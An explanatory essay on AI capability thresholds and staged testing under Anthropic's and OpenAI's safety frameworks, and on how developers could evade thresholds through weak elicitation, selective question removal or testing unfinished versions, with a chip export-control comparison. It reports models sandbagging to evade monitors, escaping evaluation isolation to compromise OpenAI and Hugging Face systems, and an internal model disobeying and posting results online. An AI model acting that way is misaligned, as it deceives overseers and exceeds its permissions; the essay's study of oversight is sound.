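# Telling staged testing of AI models from deliberate evasion of safety thresholds

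## Thresholds and staged testing of AI models

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A threshold is a stated level of capability, computing power or safety performance at which a duty begins or a release must wait. A test that shows a model is over a threshold triggers it, and the developer may then have to build expensive safeguards, notify a regulator, postpone a launch or stop training. The duty does not start until something triggers the threshold, however dangerous the model may be.

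Developers rarely run every test on every model. They usually begin with quick automated checks and move to slower testing with human experts only if the early results call for it. This is a sensible use of effort, but it lets the developer decide which checks come first, how hard to push the model, what score counts as worrying, and when a new model differs enough from the last one to need testing. A developer that wanted to avoid the duties attached to a threshold could make those choices so that no test ever triggered it. Such a developer is hard to tell from an honest one because both might publish the same test plan and the same low scores.

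Most thresholds began as company promises. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its first framework in September 2023, following a pattern proposed by the non-profit evaluator METR. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is a later version. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with its own framework in December 2023 and later revised it as the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

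### Capability, compute and safety thresholds

A capability threshold describes something a model can do. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had crossed one such threshold, the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. On 7 August it had judged that Astra might be at this level, and it then added a requirement to monitor all use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*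 (2026) that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Crossing the threshold changed the terms of release but did not forbid it, and OpenAI put the model on general release on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026).

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Such a threshold is easy to check because nobody has to test the model's behaviour. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word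 fragments in its training text). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. Training it on two trillion more tokens would put it over but hardly change what it can do, so compute is only loosely tied to danger.

A safety threshold is a minimum standard of safeguards or good behaviour that a model must meet before release or further use. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes the case in its account of the company's release process. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A threshold can also apply well before release. Since Astra, OpenAI has run an alignment evaluation that can block even its own staff from using a model.

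A developer can evade a capability threshold by making the model look weaker than it is, and a safety threshold by making it look safer than it is. Sometimes the same choice would do both. If a developer tests a version of the model that refuses most dangerous requests, the refusals lower its score for dangerous knowledge and raise its score for good behaviour. The safety test is meant to measure those refusals, but in the capability test they hide the knowledge being measured.

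### One protocol, step by step

A staged protocol is a testing plan in which the result of one stage determines whether and how the next is run. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in effect from 14 May 2025, described such a protocol in unusual detail. Version 3 replaced it in February 2026, but the older text is still a useful example because it gives numbers and names the people who decide.

The policy paired capability thresholds with sets of protections called AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. All of Anthropic's models had to meet ASL-2 when the policy took effect. One threshold, CBRN-3, was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model at that level needed the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic then had to show that its defences held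 up against persistent attempts at misuse, and that criminals and other attackers without the most advanced state resources would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The company expected that meeting the security standard alone would occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

The first step was the preliminary assessment, an early screening that used few resources to determine whether a model needed full testing. Anthropic asked whether the new model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had undergone full testing. A model met this standard if its Effective Compute had risen fourfold, as measured on automated tests in risky fields, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), prompting and similar methods had accumulated. Anthropic measured the second condition by the calendar because it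 had no better metric. If a model met neither condition, the policy did not call for further testing, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could still order it.

Effective Compute measures performance, despite its name. Let P(C) be the score that the old training recipe would reach with computing power C, and let C₀ be the computing power used to train the old model. The new model's Effective Compute is K times the old one's if its score equals P(K × C₀). Suppose that each doubling of computing power under the old recipe adds 5 points on a set of coding and science tests. A new model that scores 10 points higher has gained the equivalent of two doublings, so K is 4, which triggers full testing. This holds even if Anthropic used no more computing power and the whole gain came from better data or algorithms. A plain count of operations would miss such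 a gain. However, K depends on which tests go into the score, how much weight each has, and how well the old trend line fits. Anthropic called the concept fairly new and its measurement an open research question.

The second step, for a model that the screening stage passed on, was the comprehensive assessment. The burden of proof here lay with the company. Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any relevant threshold, barring surprising advances in the methods that outsiders could use to improve it. The case had four parts:

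- a map of the most likely and most serious threats: who the attackers would be, what route they would take, and what they would need from a model;
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, with checks that a failure came from the model and not from a badly built test;
- a demonstration that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get sufficiently useful results out of it;
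- an informal forecast of how far more training and better technique would raise the results before the next round.

The policy allowed about a month for this work and the decision that followed, though only as an ideal.

The capability decision came third. Staff wrote a Capability Report that argued for a conclusion, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. If they chose to deploy, they first had to share the decision and the report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in Anthropic's governance. If the company could not show that the model was below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, so an inconclusive result at this stage led to stronger safeguards. The screening stage had the opposite default, since a model that was not found to be notably more capable received no further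 testing.

The fourth step, the follow-up assessment, ran while Anthropic put the ASL-3 protections in place. It was meant to confirm that the model had not also passed the next set of thresholds, for which ASL-3 would be too weak. A separate assessment checked the protections. If Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 at once, it could use interim measures with the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or storing the weights on an isolated network. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model from use or delete the weights. It also had to pause training any equally capable model until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

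The policy's second step included a further screen for two thresholds concerning models that could do AI research. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Rather than test for this directly at first, the company planned to test for an easier milestone, the ability to carry out a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. It would treat a model's failure to reach that milestone as enough to rule out both thresholds.

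### Elicitation

The third part of Anthropic's case concerned elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do in a test through prompts, tools or extra training. A test score depends on both the model and this effort. Suppose a model asked to find a flaw in a piece of software succeeds one time in ten when it gets a single attempt and can't run code. A tester who stops there records a 10% success rate. A second tester gives the same model ten attempts and keeps any that works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Giving the model a program in which to test its ideas may raise the figure further. A motivated attacker would work like the second tester, so the first tester's 10% badly understates the danger.

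Under-elicitation is elicitation too weak to show what the model could do for a motivated user. Refusals are a common cause of it. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may score near zero on a biology test and still have the knowledge, which an attacker could reach with a trick prompt or by retraining a stolen copy. Anthropic therefore committed to testing versions without the safety training that could obscure such abilities, and to considering what expert prompting and fine-tuning would add. OpenAI committed to testing a version that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best software tools available at the time. Even so, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, because elicitation techniques keep improving after the test.

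A low score can also come from sandbagging, in which the developer or the model itself deliberately lowers the model's test performance. OpenAI found that Astra could strategically underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. A suspiciously low score therefore has at least three possible explanations: a weak model, a weak test, or sandbagging.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

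OpenAI defines two levels of dangerous capability, which it tracks in three fields. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The company defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

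| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
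| AI self-improvement | Has an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

At High, OpenAI requires security controls in all three fields. For biology and cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before outside release. For cybersecurity, it further requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development under the framework until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. With Astra, the company paused some training for two weeks after a security incident involving other models, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls while it built up the safeguards.

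OpenAI's framework has two main layers of testing, Scalable Evaluations and Deep Dives. Every covered model goes through Scalable Evaluations, which are automated tests with preset scores that indicate the model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the results. If no result reaches its preset score, the group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend nothing further. It can also ask for a Deep Dive, which may include attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluation. Like Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer, the group has to use judgement, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations.

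Astra's assessment shows why the second layer exists. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the problems were published, that score could partly reflect solutions in the training data, so OpenAI built a private version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws. Human specialists then tested it against a hardened browser and operating system. It escaped the browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the machine, and on the operating system it went from an ordinary account to full control. This expert stage was the most direct test of the Critical definition, which refers to unknown flaws in hardened systems.

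These definitions date from April 2025, but on 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported this as a rewrite of rules that no longer fitted the systems being built. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. In late September it was still working out how to codify its practices for training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It was still using the old levels on 5 November, when it rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical; the previous one had been rated High (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

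### Why honest developers test in stages

The plainest reason for testing in stages is cost. An automated test can run overnight on each new version of a model, while a laboratory study of whether a model helps novices takes people, equipment and months. If a developer produces ten models a year, and each model costs $20,000 to screen and $1 million to test fully, then fully testing all ten costs $10 million. Screening all ten and fully testing only two costs $2.2 million. OpenAI cites the pace of releases as a reason for relying on scalable tests, with periodic deeper testing to check that they still measure what they should.

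Even a well-funded developer can find few people who can judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work in practice, or who can break into a hardened browser themselves. If the developer asks these experts to examine every minor update, they will have less time for a model that needs close examination.

Tests can also be dangerous. In 2026 OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity evaluations on models with reduced safeguards, because safeguards would have hidden part of what the models could do. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, along with systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The new monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped. Constantin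 reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. A developer needs a fair idea of a model's abilities to choose safe conditions for a full test, but the test is meant to discover those abilities. A milder first stage can help by giving an early estimate of them, provided the developer takes a worrying result seriously.

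Early stages also give developers warning, which they need because safeguards take months to build. A developer that learns just before release that its model has crossed a threshold has a strong incentive to doubt the result. Anthropic intended its two-to-eight-hour milestone to give warning well before a model could replace a researcher. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, OpenAI described how it was strengthening its safeguards, and it says it applied the same principle to Astra.

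These are good reasons to have a screening stage, but they do not determine how strict it should be. A developer can sincerely cite the price of expert testing and still set a screen that misses models that need such testing.

### Frameworks with legal force

Safety frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess their capability thresholds. The Act also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will impose broadly similar duties from 1 January 2027.

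The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary. A developer that signs it agrees to write and implement a safety framework, and can cite the Code as evidence that it meets the Act's requirements.

OpenAI responded to these laws with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It is OpenAI's official framework for California and its public summary for the EU Code, while the Preparedness Framework remains the company's own statement of how it handles the most serious risks. The two overlap heavily, and the top cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers a lower level of harm,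 including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Its scope also depends on the compute thresholds in the statutes, unlike that of the Preparedness Framework.

Legislators have thus set the compute thresholds themselves but largely left developers to decide the capability thresholds and how to test for them. A company under these laws must publish its thresholds and testing methods, and it can be in breach if it departs from them.

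## What counts as evading a threshold

Companies in other industries also work around thresholds. Under the first Basel Accord, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold against losses, credit guarantees longer than a year cost banks more, so banks issued 364-day guarantees and renewed them just before they expired. Búzás (2017), in *Evading international law*, treats this as evasion, meaning conduct that follows the letter of a rule but violates its purpose, and that can have the effects of a violation.

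The idea carries over to AI testing. A developer evades a threshold when four conditions hold:

- cost: crossing the threshold would cost the developer something;
- trigger: the developer makes a choice that lowers the chance of triggering the threshold;
- danger: the choice does not lower the danger that the threshold exists to catch;
- reason: the developer makes the choice because it lowers that chance.

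The 364-day guarantees meet all of them. Capital is expensive to hold, and 364 days fell just short of the limit. A bank that kept renewing was about as exposed as one that had signed for several years, and it is hard to think of another reason for choosing 364 days.

Crossing a threshold may mean expense, delay, extra work for staff or bad publicity. A developer that faces none of these has nothing to gain from a low score. If a company already puts its strongest safeguards on every model, it can run a weak test, or none, without evading anything. A company that sells a tool for finding security flaws might even welcome crossing the threshold, because the rating would confirm how good the tool is.

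Applying the trigger condition fairly means comparing the developer's test with a real alternative, such as the plan the developer had already written, the method it used on its last model, or an option that its staff proposed and its managers rejected. Every developer would fall short of the best test imaginable, because almost any test could be more thorough. Some choices that look suspicious make no difference by this measure, such as cutting ten questions that every recent model answers correctly.

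The danger condition separates changes to a model from changes to how it is tested. A developer that alters only the test leaves the model as dangerous as before. (A milder test can make the testing itself safer, as the escape of OpenAI's models showed in 2026, but that is a different danger.) Changes to the model are harder to judge, because they may reduce the danger a little but the chance of triggering the threshold a lot. If the altered model would still reach the threshold on a perfectly accurate test of the relevant ability, the developer has not lowered the danger enough to justify the lower score.

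The reason condition excludes both accidents and choices the developer made for another purpose, such as saving money. Legal theories differ on what a company must know or want before it counts as acting for a reason.

### Conduct that resembles evasion

Several other kinds of conduct can leave a dangerous model without safeguards or produce a low score, but each lacks at least one of the conditions for evasion.

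| Conduct | Example | Why it is not evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Building a weaker model | The developer leaves research on pathogens out of the training data, and the model can no longer help with a weapon | The danger has fallen |
| Honest error | A hidden fault in the testing software cuts off long answers | Nobody chose the low score |
| Careless testing | The software has the same fault, and staff would have noticed it if they had read ten answers | Staff failed to check, but not in order to avoid triggering |
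| Wishful reading | Staff who are eager to launch persuade themselves that a high score was a fluke | They believe their own conclusion |
| Open refusal | The developer admits that the model is over the threshold and releases it without the safeguards | The threshold has already triggered, so this is a plain breach |

A model that hides its abilities without its developer's knowledge belongs with honest error, at least until someone has grounds to suspect it.

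Careless testing can do as much harm as evasion, and a regulator may have good reason to punish both. Carelessness becomes evasion if staff skip a check because they suspect what they would find. Wishful reading of results is closer to evasion. The wish to launch affects the result, but through what people believe rather than through a plan to avoid the threshold. Uneven scrutiny is a useful sign of evasion. A team that reruns every alarming test and accepts every reassuring one may sincerely believe the final score, but somebody decided which results to rerun, and that decision can meet the reason condition even if the belief was honest.

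Open refusal is in one respect the least troubling for an outsider, because everyone knows that the duty exists and that the developer has not met it, whereas a developer that evades a threshold leaves a record of compliance.

### Two pairs of developers

Suppose two developers use the same biology test. It includes 30 questions about laboratory steps at which novices usually fail, and a model triggers the threshold if it answers at least 20 of them correctly. Both developers' models answer 24 correctly. One developer removes research on dangerous pathogens from its training data and retrains its model, which then answers 9 correctly. The other developer removes the 30 questions from the test. The remaining questions cover textbook biology, so even if its model now gets a higher percentage than before, that score can't show that the model would help a novice through the difficult steps.

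Filtering the training data produces a model that really is weaker. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out text on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. The resulting models kept their general abilities but did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. The effect lasted through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training intended to undo it.

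The developer that filters its data does not evade the threshold, even if its only aim is to save the cost of safeguards. Buell (2011) points out in *Good Faith and Law Evasion* that people who change their conduct to avoid a penalty have sometimes simply been deterred, which is the purpose of the penalty. Anthropic disclosed a similar attempt in April 2026, when it said it had experimented with selectively reducing the hacking abilities of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. If such an attempt works, the lower score accurately reflects what the model can do.

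Other changes to a model lower its test score without reducing the danger much. One method, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports that further training can rapidly undo it. If a developer applies unlearning, passes the test and then publishes the model's weights, anyone with modest resources can restore the knowledge. Unlearning may give real protection if customers can use the model only through a website and cannot retrain it, provided nobody steals the weights.

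The effort it takes to restore an ability is therefore a good measure of whether the danger has fallen. Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medical knowledge, their test case, during the initial training of a model with a billion parameters. Bringing that model up to the level of an unfiltered one took more than 20 times as much medical text as it took after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the same measure to ESM-2, a protein model. The researchers trained versions of it on data filtered to different degrees and measured the computing power needed to regain the lost ability. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous text that a user or a search tool supplies, so a developer that plans to release a model with web search should test it with web search.

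The second pair of developers screen their models every month and begin full testing once a model scores 50. One developer's model scores 46 at the last planned screening, and the developer stops screening, as its plan requires. The other developer's model has scored 31, 38 and then 46, with one more screening due before release. The developer cancels that screening because staff expect the score to pass 50. Both developers publish a final score of 46.

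Stopping according to plan has an ordinary explanation. Developers cannot run evaluations constantly, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes, so they set a safety buffer and decide in advance which results would show that a model is still that far from the threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly advises developers to agree on thresholds while they design a test rather than debate them while they run it. Setting the rule in advance leaves less room for convenient decisions, but it doesn't prove good faith. A developer that could predict a score of 46 might have set the cutoff at 50 for that reason, in which case it evaded the threshold when it wrote the plan.

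### Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips

A well-documented case of designing a product around a threshold comes from the computer chip trade. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued a rule requiring a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The bureau wanted to keep China from training AI models with military uses. The rule covered chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800, based on operations per second, and a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

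Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both limits. In August 2022 the company had already disclosed that an initial US ban put at risk $400 million in quarterly sales that it expected from China (Fortune, 2023). Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and the H800, which had slower data links but essentially the same processing power for AI work. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so the slower links were enough to avoid the requirement. A spokesperson told Reuters in Nvidia's defence that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit, a statement repeated in Wccftech's *NVIDIA A800 Data Center GPU Accelerators Are Designed For China*.

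Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so slow links waste some of the chips' computing power. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, thought the A800 was a significant downgrade for data centres of that size, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*. Within a year, the regulator came to a different view. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reported that some chips outside the 2022 controls could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The passage names no company, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, connects it to the chips that Nvidia and others had legally designed to stay below the limits.

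The Bureau announced its response on 17 October 2023. It dropped the limit on data links, so a processing score of 4,800 was now enough for a data-centre chip to need a licence. It also added a limit on performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a score of 1,600 or more needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92.

The density limit was meant to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. A chip with a score of 5,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6.25. If the design is cut in half, each piece scores only 2,500, far below the 4,800 threshold, but its area also falls to 400 square millimetres, so its density is still 6.25 and it still needs a licence. The Bureau set the limit just below the A100's density of 6.04, as Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with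 October 17 Controls* (2023) observed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also expected companies to design chips to the new limits, and it created a buffer zone beneath them. According to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), anyone exporting a chip just below the threshold to China had to notify the government, which would decide within 25 days whether the sale needed a licence. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) described this as a grey zone for chips that met the new density limit but might "contravene the original intention of the rule". That December, Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around a cut line in a way that enabled China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Fortune, 2023).

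In November 2025, the White House told other agencies that it would not allow sales of a newer scaled-down chip, the B30A, and Nvidia began modifying the design, according to Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025). President Trump then allowed sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's more advanced chips, subject to licences (Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*). On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

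Three of the four conditions are easy to apply to the A800 and H800. Crossing the limit would have cost Nvidia sales, the slower links kept the chips below it, and Nvidia chose those links in order to stay below it. The fourth condition, which concerns danger, is disputed. The slower links reduced the danger somewhat. But if the Bureau was right that the chips could still train AI models nearly as well, the reduction was too small, and Nvidia evaded the limit in the sense used here while obeying the law.

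### When the line is a poor proxy

Many people would resist that conclusion because the regulator chose to measure data links when it could have measured something else, and a company has to be able to rely on the number in the rule. In *Bullen v. Wisconsin* (1916), Justice Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that when the law draws a line, a party on the safe side is legally none the worse for having used everything the law permits. According to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their 'control'*, Raimondo conceded that export controls had traditionally relied on such lines, but she wanted to replace them with a continuing dialogue in which officials would tell companies what the controls were meant to prevent. A company can't easily design a product around an intention that officials may later explain differently.

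The same objection applies to compute thresholds. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that computing power is a cost developers try to cut whether or not anyone regulates them. A model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations may be the result of good engineering by people who never thought about the threshold. And if the threshold is a poor guide to danger, some models above it are harmless, so a developer that stays below it may only be avoiding a pointless burden.

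The opposing view starts from the fact that regulators measure data links or training operations as proxies for danger, which they cannot measure directly. A company that knows where a proxy fails to track danger can lower the measurement without reducing the danger, and the worse the proxy, the easier this is. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that building on an existing model can cut the computing power needed for training by up to about 90%. A model that would have taken 5 × 10²⁵ operations from scratch might then take 5 × 10²⁴, half the EU's threshold, with the same abilities. A developer can also use less computation in training and let the model use far more each time it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that the threshold encourages companies to get their models under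 it without necessarily making them less dangerous.

Holmes can be cited on this side too. Bullen put nearly a million dollars into a trust, but he kept the power to take it back and received all the income until his death. Holmes declined to call this evasion, but wrote that people who condemn an act as evasion mean it is on "the wrong side of the line indicated by the policy". The Court let Wisconsin collect its inheritance tax because Bullen had, in substance, never given the money up.

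The two views conflict less than they seem to. The first is mainly about legality and fair warning, but a company can evade a threshold without breaking the law, or even without doing anything wrong if the threshold is foolish enough. If a threshold is a poor proxy, that is a reason to redraw it and perhaps to go easy on companies that designed their products to stay under it, but it doesn't make those products less dangerous. Fair warning also depends on whether the company could have known the rule's purpose, and the US government had published its reasons for restricting the chips.

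The excuse that a threshold was badly drawn is even weaker for most capability thresholds. Nvidia had to work with limits that a regulator wrote, whereas AI developers mostly write their own. A developer that finds that a test has become a poor measure of danger can replace it, and is often the only party that knows about the problem.

### When only the reason differs

In the chip case, the reason was clear but the danger was disputed. AI testing more often raises the opposite problem, where the danger is clear but the reason is disputed. Suppose a developer is about to test a model's hacking ability and plans to let the model run code. Setting up the tools would cost $300,000 and take two weeks. A manager decides to go without them. The model scores 45, below the trigger of 50, but would have scored 60 with the tools.

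Whether the developer evaded the threshold depends on why the manager made the decision. Crossing the threshold would have been costly, and the decision made that less likely without making the model any less dangerous. But all of this would be true whatever the motive, and the test report would be the same. If the manager wanted to save the money, the decision was under-elicitation, and perhaps careless. If the manager had seen a forecast of 60 and wanted to avoid that result, it was evasion.

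Deleting flawed questions raises the same difficulty. If reviewers find 12 questions whose official answers are disputable, and the model was marked correct on 11 of them, removing all 12 could take the model below the threshold. Test designers should remove bad questions, and they may well have removed these without looking at the scores. Or they may have looked for flaws only among the questions the model got right.

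Buell argues that the law should judge such cases directly by the actor's state of mind. The usual alternatives are narrow rules that regulators must keep rewriting, as the Bureau did with its chip limits, or broad standards that also catch people who don't deserve it. Judging by state of mind avoids both problems, but it requires evidence about a decision that may have had more than one motive. The manager who dropped the tools may have wanted to save $300,000 and also been glad to avoid a score of 60. If the manager would have dropped them for the saving alone, the decision is hard to call evasion. If the manager would have paid for any test likely to produce a low score, the decision depended on the forecast, even though the saving was real.

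## How a staged protocol can miss a threshold crossing

The manager who drops the tools to save $300,000 weakens a test at one point, but a staged protocol can be weakened at many points, from the choice of model version to the decision about what to publish. Each choice changes the protocol's sensitivity, which is the probability that it triggers when the model is over the threshold. Nearly all of these choices also have an ordinary justification, so the most useful evidence tends to be a detail that the justification doesn't explain.

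### The version tested

Developers often test an unfinished version of a model because expert testing takes weeks and the results have to arrive before launch. Suppose a model scores 44 in March against a cutoff of 50, and two more months of training add 9 points. The released model would score 53, but nobody measures it. A developer can allow for this by lowering the cutoff or by repeating the automated tests at the end. Time pressure may explain why a developer didn't run a laboratory study on the final version, but it hardly explains a missing automated test, especially if the developer ran coding and mathematics benchmarks on that version for the launch announcement.

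A developer may also test a model with its safeguards on because customers will use it in that form, even though refusals can hide dangerous knowledge. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* calls on companies to report results from before and after they add safeguards. It rated OpenAI's report on its o1 model as the most transparent of those it compared, and noted that Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions. By July 2026, evaluations often used "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public model's guardrails, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. The models that broke into Hugging Face were helpful-only, so a developer can have a safety reason to hesitate to test one. That reason is weak if the company already lets its researchers use an unguarded version for other work and excludes it only from the threshold tests.

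### Models used only inside the company

A protocol that begins when a company prepares a release will miss every threshold crossing in a model that the company never releases. Developers have had reasons to treat internal models more lightly, since the users are employees and the company can withdraw the model at once. But an internal model can still do harm outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI took the model down, improved the safeguards and put it back into internal use. Transformer reports that the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the incident, and that California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use but sets no minimum standard for it.

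Leaving out internal models can also distort a trend. Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that in August 2026 the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point. Its technical report on Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR then spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data, which included scores for three internal models better than any the public had seen. With these models included, the estimate on Anthropic's own index rose to 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

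Neither estimate reaches 2, and the interval is too wide to show which side of the threshold the company was on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold. The next day it announced that the company had met it, judging by the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

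Anthropic invited METR in and gave it the unreleased scores, which would be odd if Anthropic wanted to keep the threshold from triggering. A company would look worse if it reported only on released models while its staff worked every day with much stronger ones.

Outside evaluators have started to examine internal models directly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law requiring companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally.

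### How hard the testers try

Good elicitation takes skilled people and a lot of computing power, and a team with a launch date may settle for less. This can greatly lower a model's score. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in one part of a test suite called CyberSecEval 2. When researchers on Project Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses this case to argue that nobody can tell when elicitation is as good as it can be.

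The number of attempts a model gets at each task can by itself decide a test's result. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of underestimating their models through weak elicitation. In its only test of AI research, Google DeepMind at first gave its model one attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

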